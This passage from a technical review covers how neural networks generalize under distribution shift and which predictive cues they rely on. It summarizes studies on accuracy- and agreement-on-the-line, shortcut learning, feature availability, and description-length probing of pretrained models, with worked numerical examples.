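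Miller and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model. Two classes of points have their centers at μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with unit weight vector θ then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Suppose a shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, then moves the centers by βΔ and −βΔ, where Δ is a random unit vector. The new probit accuracy is (αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/(γσ). In d dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d along θ, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. The term with Δ therefore almost disappears, so the shift multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by about α/γ.

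This argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. That condition fails for the random features models of D'Amour and colleagues, who chose each vector they added to the inputs to harm a particular model. The trend can also break when the shift changes the shape of the noise. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images, in-distribution accuracy explained 44% of the variation if the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 93% if it varied in the same directions as the images.

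The clearest exception was Camelyon17, where models detect tumors in tissue images and are tested on images from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range remained wide when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten runs.

Checking whether accuracy under shift follows a line against in-distribution accuracy normally requires labels from the new distribution. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate this without those labels. They used the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which both make the same prediction. When neural networks' accuracy under shift followed a line, their agreement under shift also followed a line against in-distribution agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept.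 On the Camelyon17 dataset, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line well.

For the new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 on the probit scale, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% under the shift, and the accuracy line gives 87.9%. On datasets where agreement followed a line, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. Their estimates were less accurate on other datasets, but still better than those of competing methods.

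It is not clear why agreement between networks predicts how well they perform under shift, since they could agree on the same wrong answers. The main earlier theory required calibrated models, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance under shift, reports that agreement ranked models well on two shifts where calibration failed.

### How a trend can coexist with differences between runs

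The line describes models of very different quality, while copies of one model trained from different seeds have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. Suppose accuracy under shift equals in-distribution accuracy minus 10 points, plus seed-dependent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If in-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across a large collection of models, it explains 225/(225 + 4), or about 98%, of the variance in accuracy under shift. Among copies of one model, its standard deviation might be 0.1 points, in which case it explains 0.01/(0.01 + 4), or about 0.25%.

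The seed has the same effect in both calculations. A tight line therefore shows that differences between seeds are small compared with differences between the models in the collection. These differences can still be large enough to matter to someone about to use one of the copies. On Camelyon17, they are so large that no clear line remains. In-distribution accuracy can help engineers choose between a weak recipe and a much stronger one, but it is little help in choosing among several copies.

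Networks with similar average accuracy can also differ on individual inputs. The ResNet-50 runs had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on half of its images. The agreement line can predict how often two networks will disagree, but not on which inputs or which network will be right.

### When higher accuracy predicts worse results

In a structural failure, higher accuracy in distribution can go with lower accuracy out of distribution, because a model gains accuracy in distribution by relying on a feature that is misleading elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues found such reversals on Camelyon17 (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They retrained only the last layer of ten networks, which the dataset's creators had trained from different seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network,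 the versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The versions differed little in accuracy at the familiar hospitals, but the pattern became clearer when the researchers also trained last layers to differ from each other.

An earlier study of many architectures had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced its result by keeping only the versions trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band because accuracy was similar in distribution but varied widely under shift, and these differences between networks hid the trade-off within each one. Camelyon17 thus combines underspecification with a structural failure. Teney and colleagues also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In these cases, engineers who keep the version with the highest in-distribution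 accuracy will discard versions that are more accurate under shift.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the geographic region was a spurious feature. When they also corrupted many of the labels, accuracy in distribution and accuracy under the shift were negatively correlated among models that fitted every training label. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were corrupted and the models did not fit them all.

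Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant features to memorize wrong labels. Suppose a linear classifier gives a typical positive example a score of 2 and puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, together they change the score by about 0.5, which rarely affects the prediction. If a shift lowers each of them by 0.5, the score falls by 2.5 and the prediction becomes negative. In their linear experiments with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

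The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also be positive on a whole test set but negative on most of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for the subsets where this correlation was lowest. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. This can happen if models with higher in-distribution accuracy do much better on the remaining quarter. For example, a model that is 3 points worse on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the other 23% is 2.3 points better overall.

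Because searching for a negative correlation might produce one by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The subsets with a negative correlation made up half of a set of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the positive trend arises because many popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious features.

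### Training models to differ

Retraining from new seeds explores only the solutions that the training procedure tends to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search more widely by training several models together and penalizing them for relying on the same features. For each training input, the researchers compute each model's input gradient, a vector that gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in each part of the input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.

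In the two-weight model, the input gradient is the pair of weights. Models with weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit the training data, and the penalty for this pair of models is 0.5. Models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) also fit, and their penalty is 0. The first of these uses only the first input and the other uses only the second, and ordinary training from zero weights would find neither model.

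The penalty can also make models differ in ways that don't affect their predictions on real data. Suppose the models have a third input that is zero in all real data. The weights (1, 1, √2) and (1, 1, −√2) are at right angles, yet both models make the same prediction on every real input. Something similar can happen with photographs, because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabeled images to learn the directions in which real images vary, and add a second penalty for input gradients in other directions. In the example, this second penalty removes the third weight.

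They define the degree of underspecification as the share of all possible models that fit both the training and validation data but disagree with each other on shifted data. Nobody can calculate this share for a large network, so they use the number of different models their method can find as an indication. On a task that involves answering questions about photographs, they found three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the images.

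DivDis, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn, compares the models' predictions instead of their input gradients. It trains a network with several output layers, called heads, so that every head fits the labeled data but their predictions are as independent as possible on unlabeled inputs from the new distribution. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, group it with other methods that look for several hypotheses based on different features. The choice of unlabeled inputs matters because, if birds always appear in front of trees in these images too, a head that recognizes birds and one that recognizes trees will agree on all of them. Making them disagree would then force at least one to use a different feature.

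Neither method can determine from the training data which model is right, since all the models fit it. Teney and colleagues' method needs other information to choose between them, such as expert knowledge or labeled examples from outside the training distribution. DivDis uses labels for a few inputs on which the heads disagree, which are far more informative than random inputs. With two classes, exactly one of two heads is right whenever they disagree. If the better head is right in 80% of these cases, labeling 11 of them at random will identify it about 99% of the time.

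The number of labels needed depends on how clearly the candidates differ. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tested the selection of features for a sine. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two closest candidates, divided by the noise level and multiplied by the square root of the number of extra examples. The paper's bound for two known functions depends on the same quantity. As this quantity rose from 2.6 to 8.8 on an interval of fixed width just outside the training range, the share of correct choices rose from 75% to 90%. If the gap is half as large, engineers therefore need about four times as many labels to choose equally well.

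## Which of two predictive cues does a network trained from scratch use?

When two cues both predict the training labels, ordinary training produces a single model that may rely on either cue or a mixture of them. To find out which, researchers train a network on data where the cues mostly agree, then test it on disambiguating inputs, where the cues point to different labels. For example, if red triangles have one label in training and blue squares another, the network's label for a blue triangle shows whether it relies on color or shape.

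If both cues predict the training labels perfectly, any preference comes from the network's inductive bias. A preference for a less reliable cue may also lower accuracy on data from the training distribution.

### Decodability in the untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for signs of the preference in untrained networks. They generated 100,000 images, each combining one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. To measure how easily a feature can be read from a network, they froze the network's weights and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict the feature from an upper layer's activations. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, both convolutional networks, color was the easiest feature to decode from random weights, followed by shape and then texture. A decoder recovered color perfectly from the last convolutional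 layer of an untrained AlexNet.

They then trained networks on images in which two features always occurred together and each determined the label. Afterward, color was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. The feature in the pair that was harder to decode sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label.

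Decoding measures what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to choose a label. Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which features a five-layer network uses when trained on 32-bit strings. Half the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that requires comparing bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50% to 100%. They measured reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative at test time.

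Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. If the two features' errors are independent, the hard one is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree, so this preference lowers accuracy even in distribution. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have favored the easy feature. But they could learn the hard feature, since they used it when the easy one was a poor predictor.

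### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the raw input and use it. They built datasets in which they could set each property independently.

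Every example has a label y of 1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Each feature follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean yμ, where μ can differ between the features. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which equals Φ(μ). A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

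The network receives a list of 100 numbers, x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c, where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. The factor α, called the feature's amplification, changes how much of the input's variation comes from the feature, but not how well the feature predicts the label. The researchers can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing its part of the input through a random network of tanh layers before adding the two parts together. Each extra layer makes the feature's value, z, harder to recover.

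Because the features are correlated within each class, even an ideal classifier may use both. With predictivities of 0.9 for the core and 0.85 for the shortcut, the optimal rule is the sign of 0.66z_c + 0.27z_s. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure a network against this optimum:

1. They record the network's decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c.
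2. They calculate how closely the decisions follow the sign of z_s, and subtract how closely they follow the sign of z_c. This reliance score is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core.
3. They subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from the network's. The result is the shortcut bias.

In this example, the optimal reliance is about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a shortcut bias of about 0.67. A positive bias therefore means the network relies on the shortcut more than is optimal, but not necessarily that it prefers the shortcut to the core.

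### What increases the shortcut bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, the network could rely on it more than on the core feature, even if the shortcut was less predictive.

To test the effect of architecture, Hermann and colleagues fixed the core's predictivity at 0.9, the shortcut's at 0.85 and the amplification ratio α_s/α_c at 64. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias on this data. When both predictivities were 0.9 and the ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks of the same size with linear units. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks also preferred a shallowly nested feature to a deeply nested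 one with the same amplification.

The researchers then drew the two features as a circle and a square, with each shape's color determined by its hidden number. A shape's area in pixels replaced amplification. When both features were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was still biased toward the circle even when it was less predictive.

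### The NTK argument

To explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of very wide networks with one hidden layer. They made the variance within each class so small that the positive class is nearly a single point, m = (α_sμ_s, α_cμ_c), and the negative class is nearly −m. A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that it learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. On this data, the linear kernel has only one learnable eigenfunction, which is proportional to m·x. The quadratic approximation they used for the ReLU kernel has two. One is also proportional to m·x, and the other takes the same value at x and −x.

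The researchers consider how the prediction changes when one cue is stretched, which turns m into a new vector m′. They rescale the old and new predictions to the same size before comparing them, because only the prediction's overall shape matters. In the linear case, stretching a cue multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant, which the rescaling removes. The prediction is therefore equally insensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification.

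In the ReLU case, the coefficients of the two eigenfunctions are r(1 + c²)/2 and rc, where r is the length of m′ divided by that of m, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. Stretching one cue changes this angle and therefore the ratio of the coefficients, and rescaling can't undo that change. Hermann and colleagues proved that the first difference in sensitivity between the cues has the same sign as (α_sμ_s)² − (α_cμ_c)². They therefore count the cue with the larger product of amplification α and mean μ as favored. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core, the means are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut is favored when its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core's.

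This result gives the direction of the bias, but the effect it predicts is too small to account by itself for the large biases in the experiments. The difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative. If both products are equal, doubling one cue lowers the match between the old and new predictions by only about one part in four million. A simulation with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples confirmed the predicted direction, though it also used a very small variance.

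### Learning a cue first and weighting it most

A cue that a network learns quickly doesn't necessarily dominate once training is complete. In a linear model with squared error and two uncorrelated cues of equal variance, gradient descent corrects each cue's weight at a rate proportional to the square of that cue's amplification. If the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, the model learns it 4,096 times as fast. Both weights still reach their optimal values if training continues long enough, but a model stopped early would look strongly biased toward the shortcut.

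With the losses used for classification, "long enough" can be impractical. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied an example in which the target feature x₁ always equals the label y. The spurious feature x₂ equals y in a share p of the training examples and −y in the rest. For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, e^(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)), starting at zero and training with infinitesimal steps for a time t gives

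w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

With p = 0.9, the weights develop as follows:

| Training time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The classifier learns the spurious feature, x₂, early and never unlearns it. The feature's relative weight shrinks only because w₁ keeps growing, in proportion to the logarithm of t. The classifier is right on all four combinations of x₁ and x₂, so the remaining weight on x₂ causes errors only if x₂ takes larger values at test time. At t = 1,000, an x₂ six times as large as in training can reverse the prediction.

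Nagarajan and colleagues checked for this effect in ordinary networks. They added a spurious feature to a set of images so that it matched the label in half of them, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Although the duplicates added no new images, networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

Another mechanism persists however long training lasts. With unlimited training on separable data, a linear classifier with such a loss approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. In the paper's image data, fitting more examples required larger weights. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority of examples and the target feature mainly for the exceptions. As a result, the final classifier relies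 on the spurious feature even though the target feature predicts every label.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives separate formulas for learning speed and final weight in linear networks trained with squared error. The formulas are for examples that form clusters whose centers lie at right angles to each other. If a cluster contains a share q of the examples and its center is at distance m from the origin, the network learns the cluster's direction at a speed proportional to V + qm², where V is the average variance in each direction. The direction's final weight has magnitude qm/(V + qm²).

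Suppose two clusters both have m = 1, but one contains 45% of the examples and the other 5%. If V = 0.001, the network learns the large cluster's direction about nine times as fast as the small cluster's, but the final weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. If V = 0.1, it learns the large cluster's direction less than four times as fast, but the final weights differ much more, at 0.82 and 0.33. Lim and colleagues therefore object that the argument of Hermann and colleagues uses vanishing variance, which hides this difference in the final weights.

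The two groups also define bias differently. The weights in the formula belong to the best linear predictor for the training distribution, so a measure of shortcut bias that subtracts that predictor's reliance would be zero for such a network. The network's reliance on the larger clusters comes from the data rather than from an implicit bias, but this reliance can still cause errors when the proportions change.

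### Networks that learn both features

A network may represent one cue more strongly than another even when the two don't compete. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features through separate outputs, so the networks had to learn both. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. A four-layer network reached perfect test accuracy on both, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

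Part of this gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it, although the easy feature still dominated. A network can also represent a hard feature in many ways, because it can compute the feature from different intermediate steps. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant bits as part of the hard feature and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

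The bias toward easy features had exceptions. ResNets trained to report color, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned color fastest. Networks fully trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout slightly favored the hard feature. How strongly a trained network represents a feature therefore doesn't reliably indicate how easily the network learned it.

### Parities of controlled difficulty

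Availability also depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with ordinary feedforward networks (MLPs), using parities as cues. Each cue has its own d input bits, and its value is the parity of a hidden half of them. A larger d makes the cue less available because the network has to find the right half among more possibilities (12,870 for d = 16 and 705,432 for d = 22). To lower a cue's predictivity, Paren made it point to the wrong label in a chosen share of examples.

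With one noiseless cue and 8,000 examples, both architectures reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the MLP's limit rose to 22 bits. The transformer did worse with the larger dataset when training was fixed at 10,000 steps. On an 18-bit parity, its accuracy was only 51% even on the training examples. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned this parity perfectly.

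Compared with MLPs, transformers lost less accuracy when noise made a cue less predictive, but more when the cue became longer. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also found that transformers could learn certain parities from noisy inputs, while LSTMs failed even with modest noise. But the transformers typically failed on random rules that depend on only a few bits. The researchers attribute these failures partly to the transformers' preference for simple functions, since the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler than the rule that produced the labels.

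Paren then tested two cues against each other. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures always learned to use the more predictive cue. Enough data can therefore remove the preference for an easy but less reliable cue, at least when the network is able to learn the harder one.

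A harder test combined one perfect cue with five weak ones, each with a predictivity of 0.6. A majority vote of the weak cues would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fit the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect cue once it had 10 or more bits. But when the weak cues had only 2 bits each, the networks failed to learn the perfect cue only when it had 14 bits. Making the weak cues easier therefore did not make the perfect cue harder to learn, contrary to what a simple account of competition would predict. With unlimited new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse.

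The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP and the two used different learning rates and regularization. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some parities and fail on others in a similar range.

### Can availability predict anything?

Hermann and colleagues define a feature's availability as the factors that make a model more likely to use it than one would expect from the feature's statistics alone. Networks therefore overuse available features by definition, so availability can predict which feature a network will use only if researchers measure it without first seeing which one the network uses.

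Their experiments with photographs include both kinds of reasoning. They trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and found that the networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird, which only renames the result. But they also made a real prediction by choosing, before training, changes to the images that they expected to make the background less available, such as enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its color. Networks trained on the altered images classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately.

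Lim and colleagues define availability as the alignment of a labeling with the kernel's fastest-learned eigenfunctions. For photographs, they chose the shortcut labeling based on a trained network's answers. On Waterbirds, the network recognized only 47% of the waterbirds on land, so they gave that whole group the shortcut label "landbird". They found that this labeling was more closely aligned with the kernel than the true labels were. Since they had chosen the labeling to match the network's answers, the alignment did not predict those answers.

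Their experiments with handwritten digits avoid this problem because they fixed the shortcut label in advance as the digit's color or a patch in the corner. The shortcut label had the higher alignment, and early in training the networks' answers matched it better than they matched the true label. By the end, the answers matched the true label better, with an accuracy of about 92% on colored digits, compared with over 98% for networks trained on the original digits. Availability here predicted which cue the network followed first, but not which it mainly relied on at the end.

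| Measure of availability | Can researchers obtain it before seeing the network's choice? |
|---|---|
| Decodability from the untrained network | Yes |
| Amplification, nesting, area in pixels or number of bits | Yes, if they build or alter the data themselves |
| Alignment with the NTK | Yes, if they use the untrained network and fix the labeling in advance |
| Speed of learning | Yes, if they train separate networks on each cue alone |
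| Strength in the trained network's representation | No |
| Reliance beyond the optimal classifier's | No |

Decodability is the easiest of these measures to apply to natural images, because it requires only an untrained network and labels for each feature. Researchers have used a related measure, description length, on pretrained models before fine-tuning them. But the evidence from untrained networks is mainly a ranking of three visual features and one comparison between an easy and a hard feature of bit strings, and many other measures of simplicity would rank these features the same way.

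A ranking is also not enough when the cues differ in predictivity, because the outcome then depends on how much reliability the network gives up for an easier cue. The theorem of Hermann and colleagues quantifies this trade-off as the product of amplification and mean, but only for their idealized data. In Paren's experiments, the outcome also changed with the amount of training data, which none of the measures computed from an untrained network accounts for.

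## Can probing a pretrained model predict which cue it will use after fine-tuning?

A pretrained model can already represent many features, so its preference between two cues can come from its earlier training as well as its architecture. If researchers could measure how easily the model can use each cue before fine-tuning, they might be able to predict which one it will use afterward.

Researchers usually look for features in a model with a probe. Like Hermann and Lampinen's decoders, a probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's internal activations, or representations. Probes recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT fine-tuned on MNLI tends to treat a sentence as implying any rearrangement of its words. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a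 model would rely on the weaker of two features when its representations contain both. They suspected that the weaker feature was easier to extract, and to test this they needed a way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted.

### Measuring ease in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of ease, because a probe can also memorize answers that the representations don't contain. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In their online code, a sender and a receiver agree on a probe, its random seed and its training algorithm, and then proceed in blocks:

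1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe assigned probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, usually doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has every label.

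With S blocks, the total description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the representations and labels in the next one. Suppose there are 100 labels, two classes and three blocks. The probe learns an easy feature from 10 examples but needs 40 to learn a hard one:

| Labels | Easy feature | Hard feature |
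|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 11–40 | 4.56 bits (p = 0.9) | 30 bits (p = 0.5) |
| 41–100 | 0.87 bits (p = 0.99) | 9.12 bits (p = 0.9) |
| Total | 15.43 bits | 49.12 bits |

A probe trained on all 100 examples might predict both features equally well, but the hard feature takes three times as many bits because the probe learned it later. Sending the labels without a model would take 100 bits. A bad probe can require even more, since a label it gives a probability of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits instead of 1.

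Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early pretrained language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary, which it could only memorize. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length was also higher for the random tags, as it should have been, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% for the random tags and 97.5% for the real ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits.

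### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues call a feature more extractable if its description length is shorter. They consider tasks with two classes, in which a target feature always determines the label and a spurious feature often accompanies it. This gives four groups of examples:

| Group | Target feature | Spurious feature | Label | In the fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
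| Both | present | present | 1 | yes |
| Neither | absent | absent | 0 | yes |
| Spurious-only | absent | present | 0 | in a chosen share |
| Target-only | present | absent | 1 | no |

Without spurious-only examples, the two features predict the labels equally well. Each spurious-only example is evidence against the spurious feature, so the researchers used the share of such examples as their measure of evidence. They measured relative extractability as the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract. In the numerical example, the ratio would be 0.31 if the easy feature were spurious and the hard one were the target. They hypothesized that a model needs less evidence to adopt the target feature when this ratio is higher.

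They first tested it on a small LSTM trained from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and the target was one of four other features. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were spurious-only. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. That target's description length was almost 400,000 bits, more than it would take to send the labels without a model, because the probes overfitted the small early blocks.

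The main experiment used 20 sets of English sentences generated from templates. The task was to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the target feature was whether the sentence obeyed a particular rule. Seven sets concerned subject-verb agreement, four concerned words such as "ever" that need a suitable context such as a negation, and nine concerned verbs whose object is missing, as in "I know what he recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, tense, singular nouns and particular words. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation, but in the wrong place for "ever", so it is a spurious-only example.

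The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, and an LSTM with pretrained GloVe word vectors, on about 2,000 sentences per run. They tried seven shares of spurious-only examples, from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). The table gives the rank correlation between this lowest share and three possible predictors. A negative correlation with the ratio means models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract.

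| Model | Ratio of description lengths | Spurious feature's length alone | Target feature's length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

In the sets with the highest ratios, the transformers used the target feature even when no training example favored it over the spurious one. In those cases, probing had correctly predicted which feature the models would use, even though the fine-tuning data did not determine it.

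The ratio accounts for about two thirds of the variation in ranks for BERT but only a quarter for GPT-2. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's description length alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did, while the target feature's description length was nearly useless. The probes of these two models seem to have measured mainly how hard the shortcut was to learn, and much less how well pretraining had prepared the model for the grammatical rule.

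The tests also couldn't distinguish a model that uses only the target feature from one that requires both features. A rule that requires both gives the correct label for the "both", "neither" and spurious-only groups and fails only on target-only examples. Lovering and colleagues had no target-only sentences in the grammatical experiment because these are often hard to construct. A near-perfect score there shows that a model no longer relies on the spurious feature alone, but the model may still use it together with the target feature.

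### How much of the forecast is a rehearsal?

Voita and Titov kept the pretrained model's weights fixed, but Lovering and colleagues let the probe change all of them. Their probe was therefore a series of fine-tuning runs on growing amounts of data. For the grammatical target features, it learned to distinguish "both" examples from spurious-only ones, which are two of the three groups in the fine-tuning data. The probe therefore partly repeats, on a smaller scale, the fine-tuning it is used to predict. The prediction is still useful because the probe learns one feature at a time, so its results don't directly show which feature the model will use when it could use either. But the method needs labeled examples of both features, so engineers must already suspect which shortcut the model might learn.

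A good argument for probing the whole model is that fine-tuning trains the whole network, so a probe that keeps it frozen might measure the wrong bias. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that a representation has an inductive bias only in combination with a particular probe. They score each combination by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it assigns to all the labels before training on any of them. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones, so its negative logarithm is the length of an online code that updates after every label. Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the representation.

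### Does extractability cause the choice?

Lovering and colleagues stress that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature more extractable, then checking whether the model's choice of feature changes.

In a simple model, pretraining can clearly cause the preference. Suppose a diagonal linear network has two inputs, and each weight is the product of two equal factors. Pretraining leaves a weight of 1 on the first input and 0.01 on the second, and fine-tuning uses inputs (c, c) with labels 2c. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its current size, so both nearly double, to 1.98 and 0.02. An ordinary linear model starting from the same weights would add the same amount to both and end near 1.5 and 0.5. On the input (1, −1), where the cues disagree, the diagonal network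 predicts 1.96 and the ordinary model 0.99, so the diagonal network keeps much more of its preference for the first cue. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives the exact generalization error of diagonal networks after pretraining and fine-tuning, which depends on the initial weights as well as the tasks. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them.

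Removing a feature from a real model can contradict what a correlation suggests about the feature's role. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of a model that finds documents relevant to a query. Gender was easier to extract from the models' representations than occupation, which suggested that the models might use gender as a shortcut. On queries that required information about gender, its extractability correlated strongly with performance. But when the researchers removed gender from the representations, the models still performed differently on queries about women and men. The researchers concluded that this difference probably came from the queries or the documents.

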